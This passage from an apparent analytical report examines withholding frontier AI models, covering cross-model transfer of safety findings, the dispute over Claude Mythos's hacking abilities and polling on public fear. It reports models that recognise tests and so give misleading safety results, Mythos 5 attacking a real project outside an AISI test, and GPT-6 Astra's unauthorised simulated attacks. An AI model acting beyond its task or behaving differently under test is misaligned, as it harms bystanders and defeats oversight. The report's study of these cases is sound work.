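A few well-funded evaluators, by contrast, have the staff and skill to study the newest models but are limited by how much access developers allow. Under agreements with the developers, they have produced some of the best evidence about those models, including the o3 experiment. This supports giving them more access, but it gives less support to the critics' larger claim that the whole field needs the weights, because a few contracted teams got these results without the weights being published. However, those teams work within a scope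 agreed with the developers.

### How well results carry over from one model to another

Access to withheld models would matter little if findings on public models reliably held for them. Chlenski and colleagues tested this more directly than anyone had before. They gave eight open-weight models and three closed ones 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage to read. For each question they calculated the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". A model that gives 80 per cent to "yes" and 20 per cent to "no" has log-odds of about 1.39, and one that gives each 50 per cent has log-odds of 0.

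The researchers then deleted one sentence from the prompt and asked again. If the deletion moved a model from 80 per cent to 50 per cent, the sentence scored 1.39, the change in log-odds. After 27,516 deletions, they knew which sentences each model relied on and could compare any two models on both their answers and what drove them. They made these comparisons using r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's can account for, which runs from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

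| Compared models | Agreement on answers (r²) | Agreement on what drives them (r²) |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, middle result | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Open and closed models, worst pair | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama | 0.96 | 0.83 |

An open model thus predicted a closed model's answers fairly well but its reasons poorly. Even the first figure overstates how closely the answers matched, because much of the agreement came from both models getting the answer right. Agreement between Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and GPT-4o was 0.66 over all the questions, but only 0.42 on questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 0.35 on those whose correct answer was "no". However, when two models both answered correctly, they could agree more closely on the reasons than on how confident to be.

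The study also suggests that seeing inside a model can mislead researchers. Attention patterns, which show which earlier words a network draws on as it works, looked much the same in all the open models examined, with a median r² of 0.90. But those patterns were almost useless for predicting which sentences mattered to the closed models, where the figure was 0.001. A researcher could find the same pattern in one open model after another and wrongly conclude that it explained language models in general. Deleting sentences, which needs only an API, was the better test.

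Yes-or-no questions about a short passage are very different from deception or hacking, and the closed models in the study were not the newest ones. The results can't be used to estimate how often a particular safety finding will transfer from one model to another. But they do make it unsafe to assume that it will, and they suggest that transfer works best between closely related models. Even being in the same family doesn't guarantee it, since the smallest Qwen model agreed poorly with every other model, including the larger Qwens.

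Meta designed OPT to resemble GPT-3, and the two had similar average scores on standard tests, but they differed in ways that matter for safety. OPT produced toxic text more often, and on one test it preferred a stereotyped sentence to its opposite 69.5 per cent of the time, against 67.2 for GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suspected the large number of unmoderated Reddit posts in OPT's training data. Someone who studied OPT's biases to learn about GPT-3's would also have been studying the effects of Meta's choice of data.

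Earlier researchers had found that adding worked examples to the prompt did not improve GPT-3's performance on a broad test of knowledge. Black and colleagues found that GPT-NeoX-20B and a rival family of open models did improve with examples, and warned against drawing strong conclusions about a test from one model. Without public models to compare, people might have mistaken a quirk of GPT-3 for a general property of language models.

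A result that was sound when researchers obtained it may also not hold for a more capable model. In an early example from OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, detectors trained on the small version did badly on text from the large one. Models that recognise tests are a more serious example. The same safety test can give accurate results on a model that can't tell it from ordinary use and misleading results on a model that can. Researchers who have only the older model will keep getting reassuring results. This is the best reason to have at least some outsiders examine each new model before the public relies on it.

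### Using the newest models to do the research

Critics in 2019 wanted GPT-2 so that they could study it. By 2026, researchers had a second reason to want the newest model, because it could do part of their work. In Anthropic's study of weak-to-strong supervision, the models under study were publicly available to download, but Claude carried out the most successful research on them. An outside group might have all the model weights it needs and still fall behind a company whose staff have a better AI assistant.

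A forum post from mid-2026, *Model access for third-parties*, argues that this is now the more important loss. Its author guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months, and uses a forecast of how much AI will speed up software research to illustrate the effect. Under this forecast, the newest model in June 2028 would make the work 2.8 times as fast, and a model three months older would make it about twice as fast. By May 2029, the newest model would make it 1,700 times as fast and the older one 84 times, so outsiders with a three-month delay would work at about a twentieth of the speed of those with the newest model.

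The author expects the table to exaggerate, because outsiders do kinds of work that AI speeds up less. A forecast that reaches 1,700 is also a weak basis for any precise claim. But the reasoning holds without the forecast. If each new model improves research by more than the last one did, outsiders lose more research to a fixed delay every year. Companies may also withhold more in future. Helen Toner of CSET told Nature, in *Too dangerous to release*, that she expected the restricted release of Claude Mythos to be the first of a series.

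One commenter on the post replied that access for studying models was about as important as access for using them as assistants, and that the two require different things. Researchers who use a model as an assistant need it to be fast, cheap and willing to carry out their requests, while those who study a model need to retrain it or look inside it. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 mainly affected the first group. The post's author had not heard of refusals blocking safety research, but several commenters who did such research had encountered them. One said that cybersecurity safeguards had been a "huge issue" for work on controlling AI systems that might misbehave, even with the older Claude Opus 4.8.

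### What it would take to measure a slowdown

Nobody appears to have measured how much withholding slows safety research. The evidence is individual cases, such as the two months the Washington group spent building Grover, and complaints from people who want more access. There is also no good count of where safety research happens. Black and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the labs with the strongest models employed far fewer people to work on ethics and alignment than on new capabilities, but they gave no figures. The commenter who predicted that most safety work would take place outside the leading company when it mattered most gave no figures either.

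The dependence is harder to measure when safety organisations don't disclose what access they have. In the same discussion, a METR employee said that always working under Fable 5's safeguards would be bad for METR's ability to measure how well AI does AI research, but that METR had not, to the employee's knowledge, said publicly what access it had. One commenter thought this sensible, since a lab that makes an exception for one group doesn't want requests from all the others. Another thought it self-defeating for safety organisations to keep quiet about restrictions that hamper them. The second commenter is clearly right as far as measuring the problem is concerned. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) treated researchers' access needs as something to investigate. A yearly survey could ask which projects people had dropped or changed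 because they couldn't get a model.

Someone could also go through each year's safety papers and record which model each one studied, how far it trailed the best model of the time, and who employed the authors. If academics were using ever older models while company researchers used new ones, that widening gap would not in itself show harm, because the older models might have been adequate.

A company could test whether published findings on open models also hold for a model it has withheld by letting outsiders repeat a random sample of the experiments on that model. If 45 of 50 findings held, researchers would lose little by working on public models. If only 20 did, much of what the field believed about frontier models would be doubtful, and the failures would show which kinds of question most need access. Chlenski and colleagues have worked out a version of this test for simple questions.

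The best way to test whether withholding models slows safety research would be to assign early access at random. Developers usually have more qualified applicants than places, so a company could give access to a randomly chosen half and compare the two groups' research a year later. Sudden changes in access are less useful as tests. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 affected every customer, which left no comparison group, and the one British institute that lost access to Mythos 5.1 is too small a sample.

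Even if access were assigned by lottery, comparing the winners with the losers would probably understate its benefit, because the losers would learn from the winners' published findings. Counting papers could also make access look more valuable than it is, since a group with a new model can quickly write several about its oddities, whether or not anything useful comes of them. It would be more useful to count the serious faults that winners and losers each found first, and how many of those the developer then fixed.

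## Whether the warnings about Claude Mythos were exaggerated

OpenAI warned about GPT-2 without publishing a test of any misuse it feared. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described in detail what the model had done, and outsiders soon ran their own tests. This makes it much easier to check whether Anthropic exaggerated the danger than whether OpenAI did.

### What Anthropic announced

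On 7 April Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, because the model was so good at finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, whose author has worked as a penetration tester (someone paid to break into systems and report how), compares a vulnerability to a weakness in a padlock's design and an exploit to a pick made to fit it.

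Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave three examples, all patched by then. OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone crash a machine by connecting to it. FFmpeg, which many programs use to play video, had a flaw in a line of code that automatic tests had run five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model had combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

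In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that they put a program and its source code on an isolated system, asked the model to find a security vulnerability, and let it experiment. They had not trained it specifically for this. They said the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, so other companies could expect the same as their models improved.

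Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and partners who kept using it afterwards would pay. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

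The system card gives the model's hacking skills as the main reason for withholding it. Anthropic added in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for dangerous models, did not require this. The card's risk assessment under that policy covers chemical and biological weapons, models that act against their makers' intentions, and AI that speeds up AI research, but not hacking. It concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. Anthropic therefore used its own judgement, and outsiders had no published threshold to check the decision against.

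The company was more worried about Mythos's ability to develop exploits than its ability to find flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into working parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete one. Much of the later argument about hype was instead about whether Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws.

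### What the critics said

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published on 8 June 2026, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. He said it was "just not true" that Mythos found vulnerabilities better than other models. He also found it strange that almost none of the reported flaws had been fixed, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing the details.

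Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". He had expected a long list of flaws when someone scanned curl with the model, but it found one minor vulnerability.

Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, accepted that Anthropic's results were real. But he argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could do a lot of the same analysis, and that the expertise built into the system around a model mattered more than the model. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's published records and said the numbers were inconsistent.

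Some of these critics have interests of their own. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers believe they don't need Mythos. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* reports that Schneier advises AISLE and relied mainly on its research in a video where he called Mythos "marketing hype".

Other specialists took the warning seriously. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as capable as elite security researchers, although the model had found no entirely new kinds of flaw. Lee Klarich, who leads product management at Palo Alto Networks, a security company and Glasswing partner, wrote that the newest models were probably even better at finding vulnerabilities than the company had first realised. The security company XBOW called Mythos "a major advance". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos if anybody with a credit card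 could use it. Unlike most commentators, these companies had tried the model. However, Anthropic had chosen them for access, and a security company may gain customers when people worry about hacking.

The two sides were often answering different questions. A model can be very good at hacking without being the only model that good, and even if it were the only one, withholding it might still be a mistake.

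### What the partners found and fixed

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May under the same name, reported that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of the four usual grades. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

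The Firefox result is hard to dismiss as marketing, because Mozilla had to change its code to fix the flaws. The 10,000 figure is weaker evidence because Anthropic published only the total. It withheld the individual flaws because describing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. The finder of a flaw customarily gives the software's makers 90 days before publishing it.

Anthropic also published a cryptographic hash of each finding it had reported or planned to report, so that people could check its claims later. A hash is a short code calculated from a text. Nobody can work back from the code to the text, but changing a single letter produces a different code. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can calculate its hash and check it against the one listed earlier. This partly answers Schneier's complaint, since Anthropic can't invent findings afterwards to fit the list. But the hashes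 don't show that an unpublished finding is real or serious.

Anthropic also reported on its own search of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities by 22 May and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (about 91 per cent) were real and 1,094 (about 62 per cent) were high or critical. If the rest are similar, the 6,202 include nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities.

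Garrity (2026) thought even this discount might be too small. His audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's severity ratings with those of the software's maintainers for flaws that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that severely. Maintainers may play down flaws in their own work, but they also know which parts of a program an attacker can reach. Claude clearly overrates severity, but even if only half of the 6,202 flaws were serious, Anthropic would still have been right to speak of thousands.

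Garrity also found that Anthropic's summary page counted 421 patched findings, while its detailed list showed 202. The list contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which made him doubt the company's true-positive rate. Eighteen flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. These problems suggest poor record-keeping and are a good reason not to rely on any single total, but they don't suggest that the model found little. Garrity wrote that tools like Claude were extremely valuable for finding vulnerabilities.

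The critics were right that few flaws had been fixed. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic said that most of the flaws were still within the 90-day disclosure window, that it had probably missed some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and volunteers do much of this work.

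On 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 5,087 vulnerabilities reported to 680 projects. Still only 629 of these, about one in eight, were known to be patched. Some of the reports were recent, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of them without an independent check, so those may include false alarms. The figures also cover flaws found by other Claude models. But the dashboard named dozens of published vulnerabilities, which outsiders can examine without trusting Anthropic. One let an attacker bypass the login of the chat program Rocket.Chat and gain administrator powers.

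There is very strong evidence that Mythos could find serious flaws in important software. The shortage of patches is a poor measure of the model's ability, because finding flaws and fixing them are different jobs, usually done by different people. The shortage matters more for judging whether withholding the model gave defenders enough time.

### How Mythos compared with GPT-5.5

Anyone could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so it was the obvious model to compare with Mythos. In May, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) relied on tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had found the two models comparable.

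AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level puzzles, which require breaking into a system to find a hidden piece of text. No model had solved any puzzles at that level before April 2025. The institute also built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would require about 20 hours of work from a person. Mythos took over the network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that comparison, averaged 16 steps and never completed all 32.

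However, the institute had tested an early version of Mythos. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results for a newer, stronger version that the institute received later. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, explains that Glasswing's partners had been using the newer version since April. People who said that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos were often comparing it with the early version.

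| Test | Early Mythos Preview | Version given to partners | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, complete captures | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, an imitation industrial network | none | 3 of 10 | none |
| Complete control of a browser's JavaScript engine, out of 41 known flaws | | 16 to 18 | 1 or 2 |

The results on the two networks are only weak evidence that Mythos is more capable. Each model had ten attempts at The Last Ones. If two equally good models each succeeded a little under half the time, their totals would differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The networks also had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how either would do against a well-defended system.

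The results in the bottom row are much harder to attribute to luck. They come from ExploitBench, which gives a model a description of a known flaw in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and scores how much control of V8 the model can gain. Anthropic supported the test's development, so the results call for some caution, but Mythos also ranked first on ExploitGym, a second test of writing exploits.

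Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one score and compared it with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (likely range 3 to 13), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5). The ranges overlap, but together with the V8 results, these estimates are good evidence that Mythos was well ahead of any public model at writing exploits in the spring of 2026.

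It is less clear whether Mythos was also far better at finding flaws, which Schneier had denied. Epoch found that 21 large software organisations published 142 per cent more serious vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 average, and 262 per cent more in May. A much better model could explain the rise, but so could a big increase in searching. Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. Mozilla's comparison has the same weakness unless Mozilla searched equally hard with both models.

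XBOW tried to compare the models more directly by asking them to find weaknesses in websites from the source code alone. Mythos did substantially better than GPT-5.5, but XBOW noted that GPT-5.5 was much cheaper to run and probably the better choice for most purposes. The test is private, so others can't repeat it.

The curl result suggests that the warnings were exaggerated. Mythos reported five problems, of which three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a minor vulnerability. Defenders of the model replied that there may have been little left to find, because curl is among the most carefully checked programs in the world and other AI tools had already scanned it. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* made this argument, and Fort answered it in the comments. After curl's developers fixed what Mythos had found, AISLE scanned the program again and found six more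 vulnerabilities, which received official numbers. This shows that Mythos had missed vulnerabilities and was not always the best tool for finding them. However, it compares AISLE's whole system with one scan by Mythos, and nobody has published what each cost.

Schneier was therefore too confident in saying it was "just not true" that Mythos was better at finding flaws, but Anthropic hadn't proved that it was. None of the published comparisons was a fair test. Such a test would give several models the same unexamined programs and the same budget, then have reviewers check every report without knowing which model produced it.

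### What the attempts to reproduce the findings left out

Critics most often cited Fort's experiment. He gave the code containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight found the flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system that many servers use. One uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write.

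The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. When a number becomes so large that the computer treats it as negative, two contradictory checks can both succeed. Only one of the eight models gave a full explanation. Another gave a partial one, and a third labeled the code "robust".

Fort had given the models only the relevant function and some explanation of what it did. For OpenBSD, the prompt even suggested considering how the code compared numbers that wrap around, which is the cause of the flaw. Anthropic had given Mythos a whole program. Fort acknowledged this difference but argued that a well-designed system would narrow the search before handing a small model the right piece of code. But most of a program is sound, so such a system also has to recognise code that has no flaws.

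A reader tested this by giving one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then repeated the test with six models, three times each, and they wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs. Repaired code closely resembles the faulty original, so it is harder to judge than ordinary code. But even a model that wrongly flagged only one function in ten would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a program with 10,000 functions. Someone would have to check each one, and maintainers were already short of time.

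Semgrep, another company that sells code scanners, set a task closer to Anthropic's. It gave models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 the file containing each of the two flaws, with tools for examining it, and asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw, and they mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed them to the right function.

Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* used the same two models but reported success. Vidoc ran many attempts in parallel, then filtered out findings of little value in a second pass. If both companies' results are right, the difference probably comes from the effort and skill of the people running the search. A determined team can apparently make up for a weaker model. That supports Fort's view that the system matters, but it also suggests that Mythos would be most useful to people who can't build such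 a system. Anyone reproducing a published result also knows in advance that there is a flaw to find, whereas Mythos searched without that information.

Fort's small models were weakest at the skill that had worried Anthropic most. The FreeBSD flaw gives an attacker room for about 304 bytes of data, but the attack Mythos wrote needed more than 1,000. Mythos split it across 15 separate requests, each of which wrote a small piece into the computer's memory. When Fort described the problem to the other models, none of their answers included this method. Some offered alternatives that looked plausible, such as a shorter attack that first gains administrator privileges and then does the rest, but Fort did not build or run any of them. He wrote that this kind of creative engineering set Mythos apart, although he expected the gap to narrow if the other models had tools.

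These experiments show that Mythos had no monopoly on finding flaws. They leave its lead in exploiting them almost untouched.

### From the public release to the suspension

On 2 June, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to Mythos. It predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other AI companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release.

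One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards on its hacking ability. The company had been working on safeguards since at least April and may have finished testing them that week, or it may have accepted a lower standard than its post implied. Either way, anyone who had read on 2 June that the safeguards did not exist had good reason to feel misled. That statement is some of the best evidence for the charge of exaggeration.

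On 12 June the US government issued the export directive against foreign users that led Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive shows that officials took the models' abilities seriously, but it isn't independent evidence of those abilities, because a company's claims can alarm a government as well as the public.

In their open letter against the order, the security leaders called such models "quite good" at finding and fixing flaws, but "not uniquely good". This contradicted both the view that the models were a stunt and the impression that Anthropic had something nobody else could match. The signatories wanted the ban lifted, so they had a reason to play down how special the models were. Their description agrees with the tests on finding flaws, but fits less well with the tests on exploits, where GPT-5.5 had been far behind.

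Anthropic later restored access. In October it opened a programme through which security professionals could apply to use its most capable models with fewer blocks. The programme had three levels of access, and the early Glasswing partners moved to one of them.

Rivals caught up about as quickly as Anthropic had predicted, or faster. OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity within about three months of Anthropic's June forecast. That rating does not directly compare Astra with Mythos, but the announcement makes it hard to argue that Anthropic exaggerated how soon others would have such abilities.

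### What the models did in July

In July, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that greatly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents so that even a quantum computer could not forge the signature. Experts had studied HAWK for two years without finding the attack. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic's report. HAWK was not yet in use, so the attack endangered no one.

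The result is some of the best evidence of the model's ability, because it found a weakness in HAWK's mathematics rather than a programming mistake that a patient reader of the code might have spotted. HAWK's designers accepted the finding, though they had good reason to defend their work. But one success doesn't show how often the model fails at such problems, or that no other model could have found the attack.

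That month, during a routine AISI test of its hacking skills, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project that was not part of the test. AISI said that no harm resulted. The incident shows that the model could take real-world actions nobody had asked for, and that keeping it from the public was no protection against them. It does not show how the public version would behave, because AISI had given the model internet access and turned its safeguards off.

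Anthropic had given some warning of this in April. In the system card, it called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by almost every measure, but added that the model's rare misbehaviour could be very concerning because it was so capable. Anthropic had also delayed wide use inside the company for a 24-hour review, in case the model damaged its own systems. This case counts against the claim that Anthropic exaggerated every danger, because the company rated the overall risk very low and the model then attacked strangers. In September the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also made similar unauthorised attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

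### Whether withholding was the right response

The evidence supports Anthropic's claim that Claude Mythos had the ability it described. It supports calling the model unique only at writing exploits, and only for some months. These findings don't settle whether Anthropic should have withheld the model, because that depends on what defenders could do with the time this gained them.

The best argument for withholding Mythos is that its biggest lead over other models was in turning software flaws into working attacks. Other models could already find many flaws, but exploiting them had required expertise that few people have. A public model that could do this reliably would have helped attackers who lacked that expertise, while thousands of newly found flaws were still unpatched. Epoch AI similarly thought that wide access to such abilities would probably require everyone to patch much faster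 to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's public release had caused no catastrophe. That is weak evidence about what releasing Mythos would have done, because GPT-5.5 was much worse than Mythos at writing exploits. Fable 5's release is also weak evidence, because the model had safeguards and the public had used it for only a few days when Anthropic suspended it.

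Defenders used the time before Fable 5 came out to fix flaws in their software. Mythos had been available inside Anthropic since 24 February, and some partners had it for several weeks before the announcement, so the most important software companies had roughly two to three months. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws, and Palo Alto Networks put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. Companies like these can fix their own code and send the update to their customers.

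The delay achieved much less for open-source software. Most of the serious flaws reported to maintainers were still unpatched on 22 May, and Fable 5 came out less than three weeks later. In practice, Anthropic withheld Mythos-level abilities until it was willing to rely on safeguards, a more modest aim than waiting until the world's important software was safe, which would have taken much longer.

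Withholding Mythos also left most defenders without access to it. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but by then it had given access to about 200 organisations. The others could use GPT-5.5 or Anthropic's public models, and many did. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code. This shows how much defenders could do without Mythos, but it also suggests that attackers could do a lot without it, which weakens the claim that they had to wait for it.

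On balance, a limited release was a reasonable choice in April. Anthropic knew that the model could write working attacks on software that billions of people use. The company could widen access later but could not undo an attack. Nobody has shown that the restriction prevented any particular attack, and the case for it weakened as other companies' models improved. The project's two funds suggest that Anthropic underestimated the work needed to fix flaws after finding them. It offered up to $100 million worth of use of the model and gave $4 million to the people who maintain open-source software. Partners could use the model to write patches as well as find flaws, but by May there were too few people to check and install the patches.

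## Whether withholding makes the public more afraid

The critics who accused OpenAI of hype believed that withholding a model frightens the public, and that the extra fear is unwarranted. Polls offer some evidence on whether fear rises, but judging whether it is unwarranted also requires a view of how much fear would be reasonable.

### How far the headlines went

The Verge quoted a 2019 headline that described GPT-2 as "so powerful it must be kept locked up" and attributed it to "Elon Musk's OpenAI", though Musk had left the lab's board the year before. OpenAI had doubts about its decision and was worried about fake text, but the headline presented the decision as clearly necessary and the model as a threat to humanity.

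In 2026 both Understanding AI and Nature used the phrase "too dangerous to release" in headlines about Claude Mythos. This time the phrase was close to what the developer had said, since Anthropic did not plan a general release and gave the model's hacking skills as the main reason. But readers couldn't tell from the phrase what kind of danger to expect. Someone who read only the headline might have imagined a machine turning against its makers. Anthropic was mostly worried about criminals breaking into computers, and had rated the catastrophic risks it assessed as low.

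In these examples, the press exaggerated more in 2019, when the developer had less evidence. But a few memorable headlines are not a fair sample of the coverage, and they can't show how readers felt.

### Concern was rising before Mythos

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable polling on AI is rare. One of the better series comes from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Pew asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The series began in 2021, two years after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, so it can't show whether that decision made the public more afraid.

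In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI was 37 per cent in 2021, 38 in 2022, 52 in 2023, 51 in 2024, 50 in 2025 and 52 in June 2026. Nearly all of the rise happened between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in May 2023 the heads of several leading labs signed a statement that AI might cause human extinction. Pew's question can't separate the effects of ChatGPT, the statement and other events that year. But withholding is unlikely to be the main cause, because this was when companies began releasing powerful models to the public.

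Other measures of concern about AI rose in the year before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race rose from 37 per cent in March 2025 to 43 per cent in June. The share was 45 per cent when YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens the same question in a poll that closed five days before the announcement. In a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 March, 55 per cent thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026), up 11 points from April 2025.

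Most of the rise in public fear between early 2025 and the summer of 2026 came before the Mythos announcement, so someone comparing polls from those two dates might wrongly attribute it to Mythos. The useful comparison is between polls taken shortly before and after the announcement.

### The months around the announcement

The best before-and-after evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. The centre surveyed 1,330 Americans between 17 February and 20 March 2026, and 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July; 1,241 people took part both times. The surveys included a question about what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years.

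| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95 per cent confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the country will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Opposed to new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The first two changes are small enough to be chance, but the rise in opposition to data centres is too large for that, which shows that the survey could detect a large shift in opinion. The share of people who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI fell only from 78 to 76 per cent, so months of news about Mythos don't seem to have brought the subject to many new people.

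An overall figure can stay steady while groups within it move in opposite directions. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), overall confidence that AI would act in the public interest stayed at 46 per cent between late 2024 and August 2026, but it fell from 56 to 44 per cent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 per cent among Republicans. The Annenberg data show no such split between the two parties. The share expecting a negative impact fell slightly among both Democrats and Republicans, and rose four points among independents, of whom there were only about 160.

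The Annenberg result makes a large, lasting rise in general pessimism unlikely, but it does not rule out a small one. Among the people interviewed twice, the change was −1.4 points, with a confidence interval from −5.1 to +2.3. If one adult in five had heard about Mythos and a tenth of them had turned against AI because of it, the national figure would have risen by only 2 points, which is within that interval. The second survey also began ten weeks after the announcement, so it could have missed a brief scare. And people can become more afraid of hacking without changing their minds about AI's overall effect on the country.

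One comparison suggests that people became more worried. Weimer (2026), in *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*, reported an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens taken from 29 May to 1 June. In it, 35 per cent expected AI to affect their own lives negatively, up from 28 per cent in YouGov's early April poll. However, the share expecting a somewhat positive effect also rose, from 23 to 28 per cent. Some people may have moved from the middle towards either side, or the two polls may have worded the question or its answers differently.

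Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI worsened in 2026 after improving for two years. The share of adults under 30 who thought it did more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 per cent. But a year-on-year comparison can't show whether the change came before or after April.

None of these polls isolates the effect of withholding a model. Even if concern had jumped in the summer, people might have been reacting to what Mythos could do, to the release of Claude Fable 5 in June, or to the government order that led Anthropic to suspend it days later. Researchers could separate these effects with a randomised experiment. One group would read a news story about a model that is very good at hacking, and a second would read the same story with an added sentence saying that the company has withheld the model. A third group could read that the company has released it with safeguards.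 The difference between the first two groups would be the effect of withholding, and a second interview some weeks later would show whether it lasted. If about 40 per cent of people are pessimistic at the start, researchers would need roughly 4,200 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

### What people say they are afraid of

Most of the fears Americans report about AI have little to do with withheld models. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over for Anthropic and gave them a list of 20 possible harms. Job loss worried 64 per cent, becoming unable to think for oneself 56 per cent, and misinformation 52 per cent. A rogue AI destroying civilisation came last, at 27 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*.

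That 27 per cent is far below the 45 per cent who told YouGov a few months later that they were concerned about human extinction. Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions were asked. Anthropic asked people to pick the harms that personally concerned them and then rate their worry, while YouGov asked everyone directly about extinction. Critics and defenders of withholding can therefore find figures that make the public look very afraid or fairly calm.

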